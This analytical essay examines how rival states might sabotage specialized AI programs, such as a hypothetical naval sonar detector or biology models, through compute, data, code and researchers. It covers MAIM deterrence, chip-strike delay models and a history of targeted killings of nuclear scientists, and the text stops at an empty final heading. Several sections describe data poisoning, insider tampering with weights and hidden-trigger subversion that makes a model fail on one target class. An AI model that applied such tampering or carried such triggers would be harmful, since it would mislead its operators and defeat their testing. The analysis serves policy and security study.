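# Sabotage of specialized AI programs through their researchers, data and software

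## What parts of a specialized AI program can be sabotaged?

A specialized AI program is an organized effort to build an AI system for one task or field, such as designing proteins or detecting a submarine in a sonar recording. Developers train general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on a large part of the public internet so that the models can attempt almost any task. Analysts who study how one state might hold back another's AI usually have general-purpose models in mind, and they usually start with computer chips because the largest models need enormous numbers of them. A specialized program may need far fewer, so a rival trying to stop one might gain little by destroying chips and might instead target the program's researchers, data or code.

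Sabotage is deliberate action to delay, degrade or stop a rival's program. States have used it against weapons research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of the German atomic effort in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program. These cases are all nuclear, so anyone applying them to AI has to check whether each comparison holds. For example, an AI program's software and data can be copied, unlike a uranium enrichment plant.

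### One program, from recording to use

The four inputs to an AI program are compute, training data, software and people. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP), and in practice it requires chips and electricity. Training data are the examples from which the model learns. Software includes the code that prepares the data and trains and tests the model, as well as the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who can open it can copy it.

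Suppose a navy wants a model that detects submarines by passive sonar, which means listening with underwater microphones (hydrophones) instead of sending out a pulse and waiting for the echo. This program is hypothetical, but the steps are known because civilian researchers publish much the same work on detecting surface ships.

The navy first needs recordings, which are hard to get. *UniqueShip* (2026) describes the largest open dataset of ship noise ready for machine learning. The dataset, recorded by Ocean Networks Canada's hydrophones, has more than 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels and another 977 hours of background noise. Many researchers use far less. The experiments in *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) use a public dataset of 90 recordings, the shortest of them 15 seconds long, all made on the Atlantic coast of northwest Spain in 2012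 and 2013. After cutting the sound into five-second pieces, the researchers had 32 examples of a tugboat for training and eight for testing.

A recording is also of little use for this kind of training until someone knows what made the sound. *From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026) describes how to label whole archives by matching them to AIS, the radio signal ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Each stretch of sound is then labeled with the ship's distance, the number of vessels nearby and the background conditions. A submerged submarine doesn't broadcast AIS, so the navy would have to use other intelligence to identify what it had recorded, or record its own boats on exercise. It would therefore probably have few labeled recordings of foreign submarines, and some of them would come from a single lucky encounter.

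*ONCship* (2026) describes this shortage as the field's real bottleneck, because a larger network cannot make up for a narrow range of recordings. Developers can get around it by training a model on the much bigger unlabeled archives, where it learns the general character of underwater sound, and saving the scarce labeled recordings for adapting the model to a particular job or testing it.

Training comes next. Older systems depend on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the steady tones of machinery and the beat that a propeller adds to the noise around it. Newer models learn more of these features from the data. The model predicts what made a sound, the training code compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats many times. This uses most of the compute. Engineers then test the model on recordings that were not used in training.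 *UniqueShip* puts all the recordings of any one vessel in either the training set or the test set, since a model can otherwise score well by recognizing a ship from its training data. Testing matters for sabotage too, because it is the navy's best chance of noticing that something has gone wrong.

Finally, the navy copies the weights to computers on its ships or at a shore station. Sonar operators check the alerts, and new recordings go into the archive.

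At every one of these steps, people make choices using tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and which documents do not fully record. For example, they know which hydrophone drifts in cold water, which labels were guesses, and why last year's version failed. Such a program might employ a few dozen people, and perhaps a handful of them would understand both sonar and machine learning.

### Spying, theft and the kinds of damage

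Spying and theft are not sabotage, though either may prepare the way for it. If an intelligence officer reads the navy's test reports, the program carries on as before. A thief who copies the weights or the recordings does more harm, because the rival now has a submarine detector of its own or can study the model for ways to hide from it. The navy has lost a lead or a secret, but it still has its originals and can continue the program.

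Saboteurs can corrupt the data, code or weights so that the model works badly or does the wrong thing. Doing this through the training data is usually called data poisoning. Saboteurs can also destroy something the program needs, for example by wiping an archive or burning down a server room. Attacks on people range from threats and blackmail to abduction, injury and killing. Capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hold back another state's weapons program is called scientist targeting.

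Computer security has terms for most of this. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the field's three standard headings to AI: a program loses confidentiality when someone steals its weights, integrity when someone tampers with its model, data or training systems, and availability when its computers stop working. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, covers much of the same material. Vassilev also points out in a presentation that attackers can reach a model at every stage from design to use. These headings classify harm to systems and information, so they don't cover harm to people, such as the kidnapping of an engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the security field, comes a little closer because it lists coercion, along with theft and sabotage, among the things hostile states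 might attempt against American AI. It calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring such acts a significant gap in US policy.

Banerjee and Aarne reserve "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable, and use "model subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because ordinary monitoring picks up the drop in performance. A navy would soon notice if its detector started missing most submarines, but it might not notice if the detector missed only a single class belonging to the attacker, unless its testers had good recordings of that class. Specialists disagree about how far defenses can keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes hidden triggers, hidden objectives and the compromise of components before a system goes into use, but also reports that some researchers think security measures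 will be enough to protect AI systems from tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne do not expect states to spend heavily on degrading AI models at present, partly because AI is not yet essential to developing weapons, but they expect this to change. Their doubt applies less well to a submarine detector, which is a military system from the start. However, they deliberately leave such programs out of their recommendations, which cover only the most capable general-purpose models, and they do not ask for the same security from systems trained on much smaller budgets.

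### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

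The argument for deterring AI projects through the threat of sabotage starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that alone possessed it could invent and field new weapons faster than any rival, and might find a way to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. Rivals would not be reassured by promises of peaceful use, so they would try to wreck the project before it was complete. A state that foresaw this would have reason not to begin, or at least to go slowly and in the open. On this view, it is especially important to deter states from handing AI research over to AI systems that then design their own successors without people.

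Despite its name, MAIM threatens a preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to forestall an Iranian bomb. They argue that because the attack is preventive, the threat can work even if the victim never learns who attacked.

*Superintelligence Strategy* orders a state's options against a rival's AI program by severity, starting with espionage to learn what the rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders planted or blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service tamper with the weights, the training data or the factories that make the chips, while hackers subtly disrupt training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that does too little, a state can move to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling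 or on nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centers follow, though *Superintelligence Strategy* says they will probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly assessment of the proposal, also reads them as a last resort. The final step is wider conflict, with threats to targets unrelated to AI.

None of these steps involves attacking researchers. The blackmailed insider comes closest, but that scheme uses the person to reach data or weights, and needs them alive and at work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also leaves attacks on researchers out of its sabotage methods, which are poisoning training data, interfering with power supplies or chip manufacture, and striking data centers. Elsewhere, it suggests "tracking relevant human experts", which is far from harming them, as one option for governments if controlling chips turns out not to work.

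Focusing on chips suits MAIM because the projects it targets are so large. Hendrycks and Khoja describe hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings that take up so much room and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. The state can hardly hide their power supply either. Some critics doubt that a rival could monitor even these projects closely enough, an argument made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A small program is harder still to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if a dangerous ability required only a little extra training of an existing model, other states might get no early warning and struggle to prevent it.

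The theory can also cover small programs, such as a sonar model that nobody would mistake for a superintelligence. The superweapons that *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines include a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines because an enemy cannot find them all in a first strike, so some will survive to hit back. A rival that believed a sonar program was about to remove this assurance would have a motive to sabotage it, whatever else the model could do. The German broadcaster DW, reporting on a submarine-hunting AI system, concluded that the system's success would seriously undermine existing defense strategies.

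Whether AI can do this is in dispute. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines and that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the candidate technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, gain in detection. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that can survive an attack today. This survey is the better guide to what the invented program could achieve, but it is less useful for predicting what a rival would do, because a government decides on sabotage based on its fears, before it has seen the finished model.

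### Four tests

The damage from an attack on one of the four inputs depends first on how concentrated that input is. A single act can do great damage if the navy's labeled recordings are all in one archive or if only two people understand the training code, but not if ten universities hold similar recordings.

An attacker also has to find the target. Satellite images show large data centers but not datasets, and only colleagues may know how important a particular engineer is, so an outsider is likely to pick the wrong engineer.

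The effect of sabotage also depends on how long the program takes to replace what it has lost. Sabotage can cause delay, which makes a program finish later, or denial, which keeps it from ever finishing. If the navy can buy an input again within a month, losing it delays the program by a month at most. Some inputs, unlike chips, can't simply be bought again. To replace lost recordings of a foreign submarine, for example, the navy may have to wait for the submarine to pass its hydrophones again.

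The last test is whether copies exist. Data, code and weights cost almost nothing to duplicate, so wiping them achieves little if an intact backup is in another building. Corrupting them can do more lasting damage, because any backup made after the tampering will contain it too. Extra copies protect the navy against destruction, but each is one more that a spy can steal.

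## Does a small need for computing make hardware a poor target?

Destroying chips slows a specialized AI program only if too few are left for it to finish its work. Developers often publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate how much compute that work takes. The usual rule is to multiply six by the number of parameters in the model (roughly, its weights) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of data, it processes in training. *C3P* (2026), a study of gene regulation in bacteria, uses this rule to compare models trained on DNA. The results are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ means ten times as much calculation as 10²³.

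### What specialized models take to train

Published estimates of the computing needed to train biology models vary by a factor of more than 10,000. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) estimates that several models that generate microscope images of cells took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. Protein language models, which learn from the amino-acid sequences of known proteins much as a chatbot learns from text, need more. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts ESM2-150M, one of the smaller ones, at about 10²¹ operations and the older ProtBERT at 6 × 10²¹, and attributes the saving to better-chosen data and better training methods. So a program may need little computing because people have worked carefully on its data and code, and it might need more chips if it lost that work.

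The largest biological models need far more. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that training ESM3, a protein-design model, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper assigns this figure to the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but that can't be right. By the rule of six, one pass through ESM3's 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for that version. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would reach the reported figure in a little over two passes. Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA bases, according to *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025). Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a hundred times what the original Evo needed.

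Both models would have exceeded the reporting threshold in a White House executive order that has since been revoked. The order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains.

AlphaFold 2 transformed the prediction of protein structures with relatively little computing. It trained for about ten days on Google's TPU v3 chips, according to a table in *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025). The table also lists HyenaDNA, which trained on one chip for 80 minutes, and xTrimoPGLM, which trained on 96 eight-chip servers for about 150 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the top protein language models use about ten times the training compute of models built to predict one property, such as AlphaFold.

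Navies rarely publish such figures for submarine detectors, but they can be roughly estimated. The UniqueShip recordings, including background noise, would make roughly 2.5 million five-second pieces. Suppose a navy's model uses about 88 billion operations to process each piece, as one of the microscopy models does for each image, and that learning from a piece takes three times as many operations as processing it. A hundred passes through the dataset would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training on an archive a thousand times larger would still take less than a tenth of the computing used to train ESM3.

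General-purpose models need much more computing, though less than outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, that the strongest Claude models may still have used more. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its dataset to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection may be too high if outsiders have also overestimated other companies' training compute.

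Evo 2 therefore took about 2% of 10²⁶ operations, and ESM2-150M took a hundred-thousandth.

### How many chips a program needs

As an illustration, suppose a program has 512 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice. The program could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 57 days. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) gives a 2025 price of $250,000 to $350,000 for a server with eight H100s, so the 64 servers needed would cost $16 million to $22 million. The table shows how long the same 512 chips would need for the models above.

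| Model | Training compute (operations) | Time on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope image models | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 to 40 seconds |
| Sonar detector (rough estimate) | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 minutes |
| ESM2-150M | 10²¹ | 80 minutes |
| ProtBERT | 6 × 10²¹ | 8 hours |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 60 days |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| General-purpose model | 10²⁶ | over 15 years |

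Suppose the program's country has a million of these chips and strikes destroy all but 100,000. The program would need about 0.5% of the remaining chips for its 57-day run. A general-purpose model requiring 10²⁶ operations would need about 51,000 chips to finish in the same time, more than half of those left.

The surviving chips also have to be close together, because training one model on many chips works best when fast cables connect them. Spread across 60 universities, 512 chips would be much less useful than the same number in 64 servers in one room. The government also has to give the program priority, since other users will want the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so those few companies do not have all the chips.

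A program needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a team that kept all its people but lost nine-tenths of its chips for experiments would progress at about 35% of its former speed. The formula describes a company building general-purpose models, and a small team's exponents might be quite different. But the slowdown would last only until the team got other chips. If experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run over the same 57 days, the program would need about 5,600 chips in all, which is under 6% of the surviving chips.

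Strikes on hardware would do more to slow a country with few chips. If it had 2,000 and strikes left 200, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 145 days on the remaining chips, nearly three months longer than on 512. The sonar detector would still train in a few minutes. Hardware is therefore a poor target when the program needs few chips compared with the country's stock, and some biology programs in poorer countries would not meet that condition.

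### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A quantitative model of military strikes on American and Chinese data centers roughly estimates how much destroying chips would delay general-purpose AI. The model assumes that a country needs a set amount of "effective compute" to reach superintelligence or an earlier milestone. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for gains in efficiency, so a method that halves the operations needed counts the same as doubling the chips. Published forecasts supply the growth in chips, and data on known sites show how each country's chips are spread out. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, and its share drops to 9% by the date of the strikes as export controls tighten. Software progress also depends on compute in the model, so a country that loses chips improves its software more slowly. The model calculates how much later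 each country reaches the target after losing chips.

Destroying 50 to 90% of existing chips by striking the largest data centers has little effect, because factories make more new ones every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a country kept up that pace and its suppliers escaped attack, it could replace a 90% loss in about eight months.

Striking the factories that make and package the chips produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But it works best early, before anyone has seen a powerful model, and does much less once the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both data centers and factories stays effective for longer but adds little to the peak delay. In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing chips and then 90% of the new ones each month. This works far better, but it requires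 a continuing war on the rival's data centers.

The author roughly estimates an overall delay of one to five years. An attack in the final year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years in any scenario. Even these delays would require hitting several dozen sites, some with several buildings, in a country with nuclear weapons.

The defender can also recover much of the lost time by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving chips and of all later ones to the leading AI company, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could have more chips for research than it would have had without the attack.

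No campaign of this kind has taken place, so these figures can't be checked against a real case. They are also based on the assumption that the defender keeps building data centers as planned, though the author expects many private investors to pull out after an attack. If the government didn't replace their money, the delays would be longer.

The model covers only general-purpose AI, so its delays do not apply to a sonar program. Some of its reasoning still applies, and it suggests that hardware is an even worse target when the program is specialized. Striking factories works in the model because most of the chips needed for superintelligence do not exist yet, but a specialized program can often use existing chips. Pooling enough surviving chips is also easier. If the government in the earlier example gave 90,000 of its 100,000 surviving chips to its leading AI company, a program that needed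 512 would use only about 5% of the remaining 10,000.

### Efficiency and large data centers

*Against racing to AGI* argues that even general-purpose AI will eventually stop depending on large data centers. Algorithms and chips can improve without a big cluster in any particular place, so an attacker cannot stop that progress by bombing one. As these improvements accumulate and engineers get better at training a model across many sites, developers will at some point be able to surpass today's best models without big data centers. Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would then delay progress but not prevent it.

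The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling quickly. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that it would fall about 1,000-fold in five years if trends at the time continued, taking a training run from $100 million to $100,000. The projection included cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. If it is right, small programs will be able to afford some abilities now limited to general-purpose models, and an attacker that waited would find fewer data centers worth targeting.

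But small programs may not benefit fully from these savings. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help little at low compute and more as training runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A sonar team could therefore gain little from algorithms that bring rapid progress at the big companies. That hardly matters if its model already trains in an afternoon, but it would matter to a program on the scale of Evo 2 that had lost most of its chips.

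### When a strike on hardware could still work

A specialized tool can contain, or depend on, a general-purpose model that took far more compute to train than the specialized part. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes several ways biologists now combine the two. Some systems, such as Biomni, take instructions in plain language and use specialized biological models as tools, while others, such as BioReason, feed a biological model's output directly into a language model. Counting only the compute used to train the biological part would badly understate the total for the whole system.

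How much this helps an attacker depends on where the general-purpose model runs. If the program has its own copy of the weights, the expensive training is already done, and destroying the data center where it happened would not affect the program. If the program rents the model over the internet, a strike on the provider could cut it off. Its researchers might then have to write the code themselves or switch to a weaker, downloadable model. A program waiting for a more capable general-purpose model would suffer most, because its schedule depends on the same large training runs as everyone else's.

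Many specialized programs do not depend on general-purpose models this way. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Only about 13% of the models in Epoch AI's database of biological AI are general-purpose, a category that includes ESM3 and Evo 2 as well as the leading language models. This is weak evidence about military programs, but a submarine detector trained from scratch on sonar recordings would not depend on a general-purpose model.

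Running a model can also take more hardware than a state might expect from its training. Evo 2's smaller version needs at least eight H100s to process a sequence of a million DNA bases, which *Near-Lossless Model Compression* describes as beyond most academic laboratories. *C3P* left the larger version out of its comparison for lack of compute. A government could easily find eight chips, but some jobs need thousands. *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) cites a system that screened 1.6 billion chemical compounds in under a day on 26,000 chips, over a quarter of the chips that survive in the earlier example.

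Speed accounts for much of that number. If the work divides evenly, 1,000 chips could screen the same compounds in under four weeks, and most drug or materials programs could wait that long. But a navy tracking a submarine needs a detector that processes sound as it comes in. Destroying the computers on its ships or at its shore station could stop the detector from working, even though the navy could retrain the model in minutes. This would interrupt the program's use until the computers were replaced, but it wouldn't set back the program's development.

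Specialized AI programs also depend on hardware other than chips. The sonar program needs hydrophones, cables and ships to collect new recordings, and a protein-design program needs a laboratory to make and test its proteins. NTI describes designed proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do, which could only be established by measuring them. Destroying a rare sensor array or a specialized laboratory might cause a longer delay than destroying a thousand chips, because there may be no spare to borrow. The argument for ignoring hardware therefore applies only to chips, and it is strongest for a program that already has its data and can test its model on a computer.

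### How delays combine

An attacker who hits several inputs at once usually can't add these delays together, because the program can rebuild the inputs in parallel. The delay from each input is its rebuilding time minus its slack, which is how long the program can carry on before the missing input holds it up. When inputs are rebuilt in parallel, the total delay is the largest of these individual delays.

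Suppose a rival destroys the navy's servers, which take two months to replace, its hydrophones, which take eight, and its training code, which takes four months to rewrite. If different teams do the repairs at the same time, the program is delayed by eight months, not the 14 it would take to do them one after another. If the navy also has three months of recordings that its engineers had not yet used, the delay falls to five months. In both cases the hydrophones determine the delay, and destroying the servers adds nothing to it.

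The times do add up when one repair has to wait for another. If the engineers could not start rewriting the code until the new servers arrived, those two repairs would take six months, longer than the five-month delay caused by the hydrophones. Losing the servers would then delay the program by an extra month, unless the navy could borrow some of its country's surviving chips.

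## Did killing nuclear scientists stop or delay weapons programs?

No public evidence shows that a state has ended a rival's nuclear weapons program by killing its scientists. Some killings probably caused delays, but nobody has reliably measured those delays. Nuclear programs still provide the best evidence of what attacks on researchers achieve, because states have targeted nuclear scientists since 1944 and AI has no comparable history. Most of the scientists known to have been killed worked in Iran, so the answer depends heavily on one secretive program.

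### Germany, Egypt and Iraq

In December 1944, the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to Zurich to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture. Wellerstein (2012), in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, recounts that Berg had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb. Berg decided not to shoot him. Germany was far from a bomb, so killing Heisenberg would have gained the Allies almost nothing.

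Allied and Soviet forces also raced to capture German scientists, both to weaken Hitler's bomb project and to use the scientists' expertise at home. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark include captures in their dataset of attacks on nuclear scientists. They report in *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025, republished by Georgia Tech) that scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran have been the most frequent targets since 1950.

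In the best-known Egyptian case, in 1962 and 1963, Israeli agents threatened and attacked West German engineers who were building missiles for Egypt. Many of the engineers eventually left, but West Germany had also been offering them jobs at home, so the violence can't explain all of the departures.

In 1980, Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear program, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room. Some suspect Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, though Wellerstein thought the killing didn't look like its work. That same year, Mossad allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and his firm, SNIA Techint. Jordan and Whitlark describe the bombings as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. Israel did not consider these attacks enough, and in June 1981 its aircraft bombed Iraq's reactor.

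Wellerstein could think of no other possible killing of a nuclear scientist during the Cold War, but governments feared such attacks. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi a bodyguard in 1943. In 1951, the US Atomic Energy Commission began reviewing trips to Europe by people who knew its most sensitive secrets, in case Soviet agents kidnapped or killed them. Such precautions can slow a program and limit its outside contacts even if no attack occurs.

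### Iran from 2007 to 2020

The first of the Iranian deaths was that of Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a nuclear physicist at Shiraz University, who died in 2007 in circumstances that remain unexplained. Qaiumzadeh (2025) writes in *Physics World* that many people attribute his death to poisoning or radiation exposure.

Bombers and gunmen then killed four more scientists and wounded a fifth between 2010 and 2012, according to defense analyst Dino Garner in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*. Iran blamed the CIA and Mossad. Analysts now generally attribute the attacks to Israel, but outside experts were less sure at the time. Tobey (2012) wrote in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* that it was unclear who was responsible, and Wellerstein also declined to say.

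Two of the attacks, both on 29 November 2010, targeted professors at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. One killed Majid Shahriari. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived the other and remained in nuclear work. From 2011 to 2013 he headed the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's declared nuclear program.

In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons effort. Israel is again the main suspect. Fakhrizadeh had run the Amad Plan, Iran's secret project to build a bomb, and then its successor, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials). Garner considers this killing different in kind from the earlier ones because Fakhrizadeh understood how every part of the program fitted together. But less than five years later, Israel considered the remaining scientists so dangerous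 that it killed many more of them, including several whom Jordan and Whitlark describe as his potential successors.

Estimates of how many scientists attackers killed in Iran before June 2025 range from six to ten. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) counts six, but it covers only scientists associated with nuclear weapons. Jordan and Whitlark count ten people involved in the nuclear program as a whole, which probably explains most of the difference.

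None of these killings can have stopped the Amad Plan, because Iran had already closed it in 2003 or 2004. According to records examined by the Institute, the plan's leaders met in August and September 2003 to decide how to shrink the project without losing the ability to build a bomb. They divided the work into research they could do openly, because they could explain it as something else, and research they had to keep secret. They also wanted to document what they had done and keep their best people. Shahriari and another participant, Masoud Alimohammadi, were among the scientists killed in 2010.

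Whether Iran was still actively pursuing a bomb after that is in dispute. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in June 2025 that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. If Iran's leaders had not decided to build a weapon, there was no completion date to delay, and killing a weapons expert could only lengthen the time Iran would need if they later decided to go ahead.

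### Who died in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting the 12-Day War. The next day, the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2025), announced that its opening strikes had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and called their deaths a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Earlier attackers had usually killed scientists one at a time and in secret, whereas Israel killed several at once, claimed responsibility and bombed nuclear facilities in the same campaign.

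Reports of the death toll range from nine to 19, partly because some were made while the war was still going on and partly because they cover different groups of people. The IDF first listed nine names, then added Asghar Hashemi Tabar and Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber to make eleven. Ynet's *'Iran's atomic bomb hope'* reports that Seddighi Saber survived the opening day but died in another strike hours before the ceasefire. The Council on Foreign Relations had counted at least ten deaths by 23 June, according to a news report archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. In late June, Jordan and Whitlark put the toll at 14 or more, which must include at least three people who are not on the IDF's list.

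The Institute reached 19 by adding eight people named in Iranian media to the IDF's eleven. It found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan. One was an antenna specialist. Another, Tahereh Taheri, was married to Hashemi Tabar, who was apparently the target of the strike that killed her. Majid Tajan Jari, an AI researcher, died after an explosion in a building across from his home, and the Institute could not establish whether anyone had meant to kill him. Reports conflict on whether another of the eight was a young AI specialist or a scholar of international relations.

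The total of 19 may also count one man twice. The Institute's additional eight include Ali Bekai Karimi, whose name closely resembles that of Ali Bakouei Ketrimi on the IDF's list. Persian names often have several English spellings, and little else is known about Karimi. Eleven is therefore the best figure for judging the effect on a weapons program, though it comes from the attacker. Frontline's documentary *Strike on Iran* (2025, updated March 2026) reports that *Washington Post* reporters could at first match only about five of the names to places.

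Nine of the eleven had worked on the Amad Plan. All had links to SPND, where at least six had been senior managers. The Institute's breakdown of their expertise is below, and many of them appear in more than one row.

| Expertise | Scientists, out of eleven |
|---|---|
| Explosives or their initiation | 6 |
| Neutron initiators, which help start the chain reaction | 4 |
| Measuring tests of weapon components | 4 |
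| Computer codes or simulation | at least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Foreign procurement | 2 |
| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |

Only two of the scientists killed had worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and only on theory. Most knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, a stage called weaponization. So Iran's progress in enrichment, which inspectors could measure for years, is a poor guide to what it lost when they died.

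Their average age was 60. Judging by the birth years the Institute gives, they ranged from their late forties to their late sixties, and three were in their early fifties or younger. Israel had therefore killed mainly members of the generation that ran the Amad Plan, but also a few people who might have led such work for another 15 years. Ten of the eleven had university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti. Their deaths were therefore a loss to teaching as well as to weapons research, but the men had already spent years training people who could replace them.

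### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Israel said the strikes had killed Hossein Jabal-Amelian and Reza Mozafari-Nia, who had played key roles at SPND. Garner identifies Jabal-Amelian as its head. Later in the war, the broadcaster Iran International reported that an airstrike had killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family. Ynet's *IDF strikes infrastructure in Iran* carried the report but did not confirm it.

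The war also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) notes that Iran quickly replaced them and kept fighting until a June deal to halt the war. This is weak evidence that Iran could replace its weapons scientists as easily, because a government can appoint a new head of SPND in a day, but the appointee may need years to learn what the last one knew.

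### What Jordan and Whitlark found

Jordan and Whitlark have gathered nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which nuclear scientists were captured, threatened, injured or killed. The scientists worked on the nuclear programs of nine countries, and at least four states targeted them. The United States and Israel are suspected of the most attacks, but Britain and the Soviet Union were also responsible for some.

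Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make a country want nuclear weapons more. Tobey had similarly judged in 2012 that the benefits were modest at best.

The definition is so broad that instances far outnumber killings. In a talk described by NDISC, a security studies center at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark put the number of scientists killed at 48, which Whitlark said is not many if killing scientists works but a lot if it doesn't. The remaining cases include threats and captures, which may work differently. For example, a captured scientist can help the captor's own program, and a threatened one may quit.

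The full study behind these conclusions has not yet been published. Jordan's CV, updated in February 2026, lists "Targeting the Talent", a paper with Whitlark on killing or capturing nuclear scientists, as work in progress. The paper was presented at conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the two are also writing a book. Until they publish, other researchers can't check how they coded each case or what they compared it with. Nine programs is also a small number for drawing general conclusions, especially when so many of the attacks were on only three of them.

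### Did the June 2025 killings do lasting damage?

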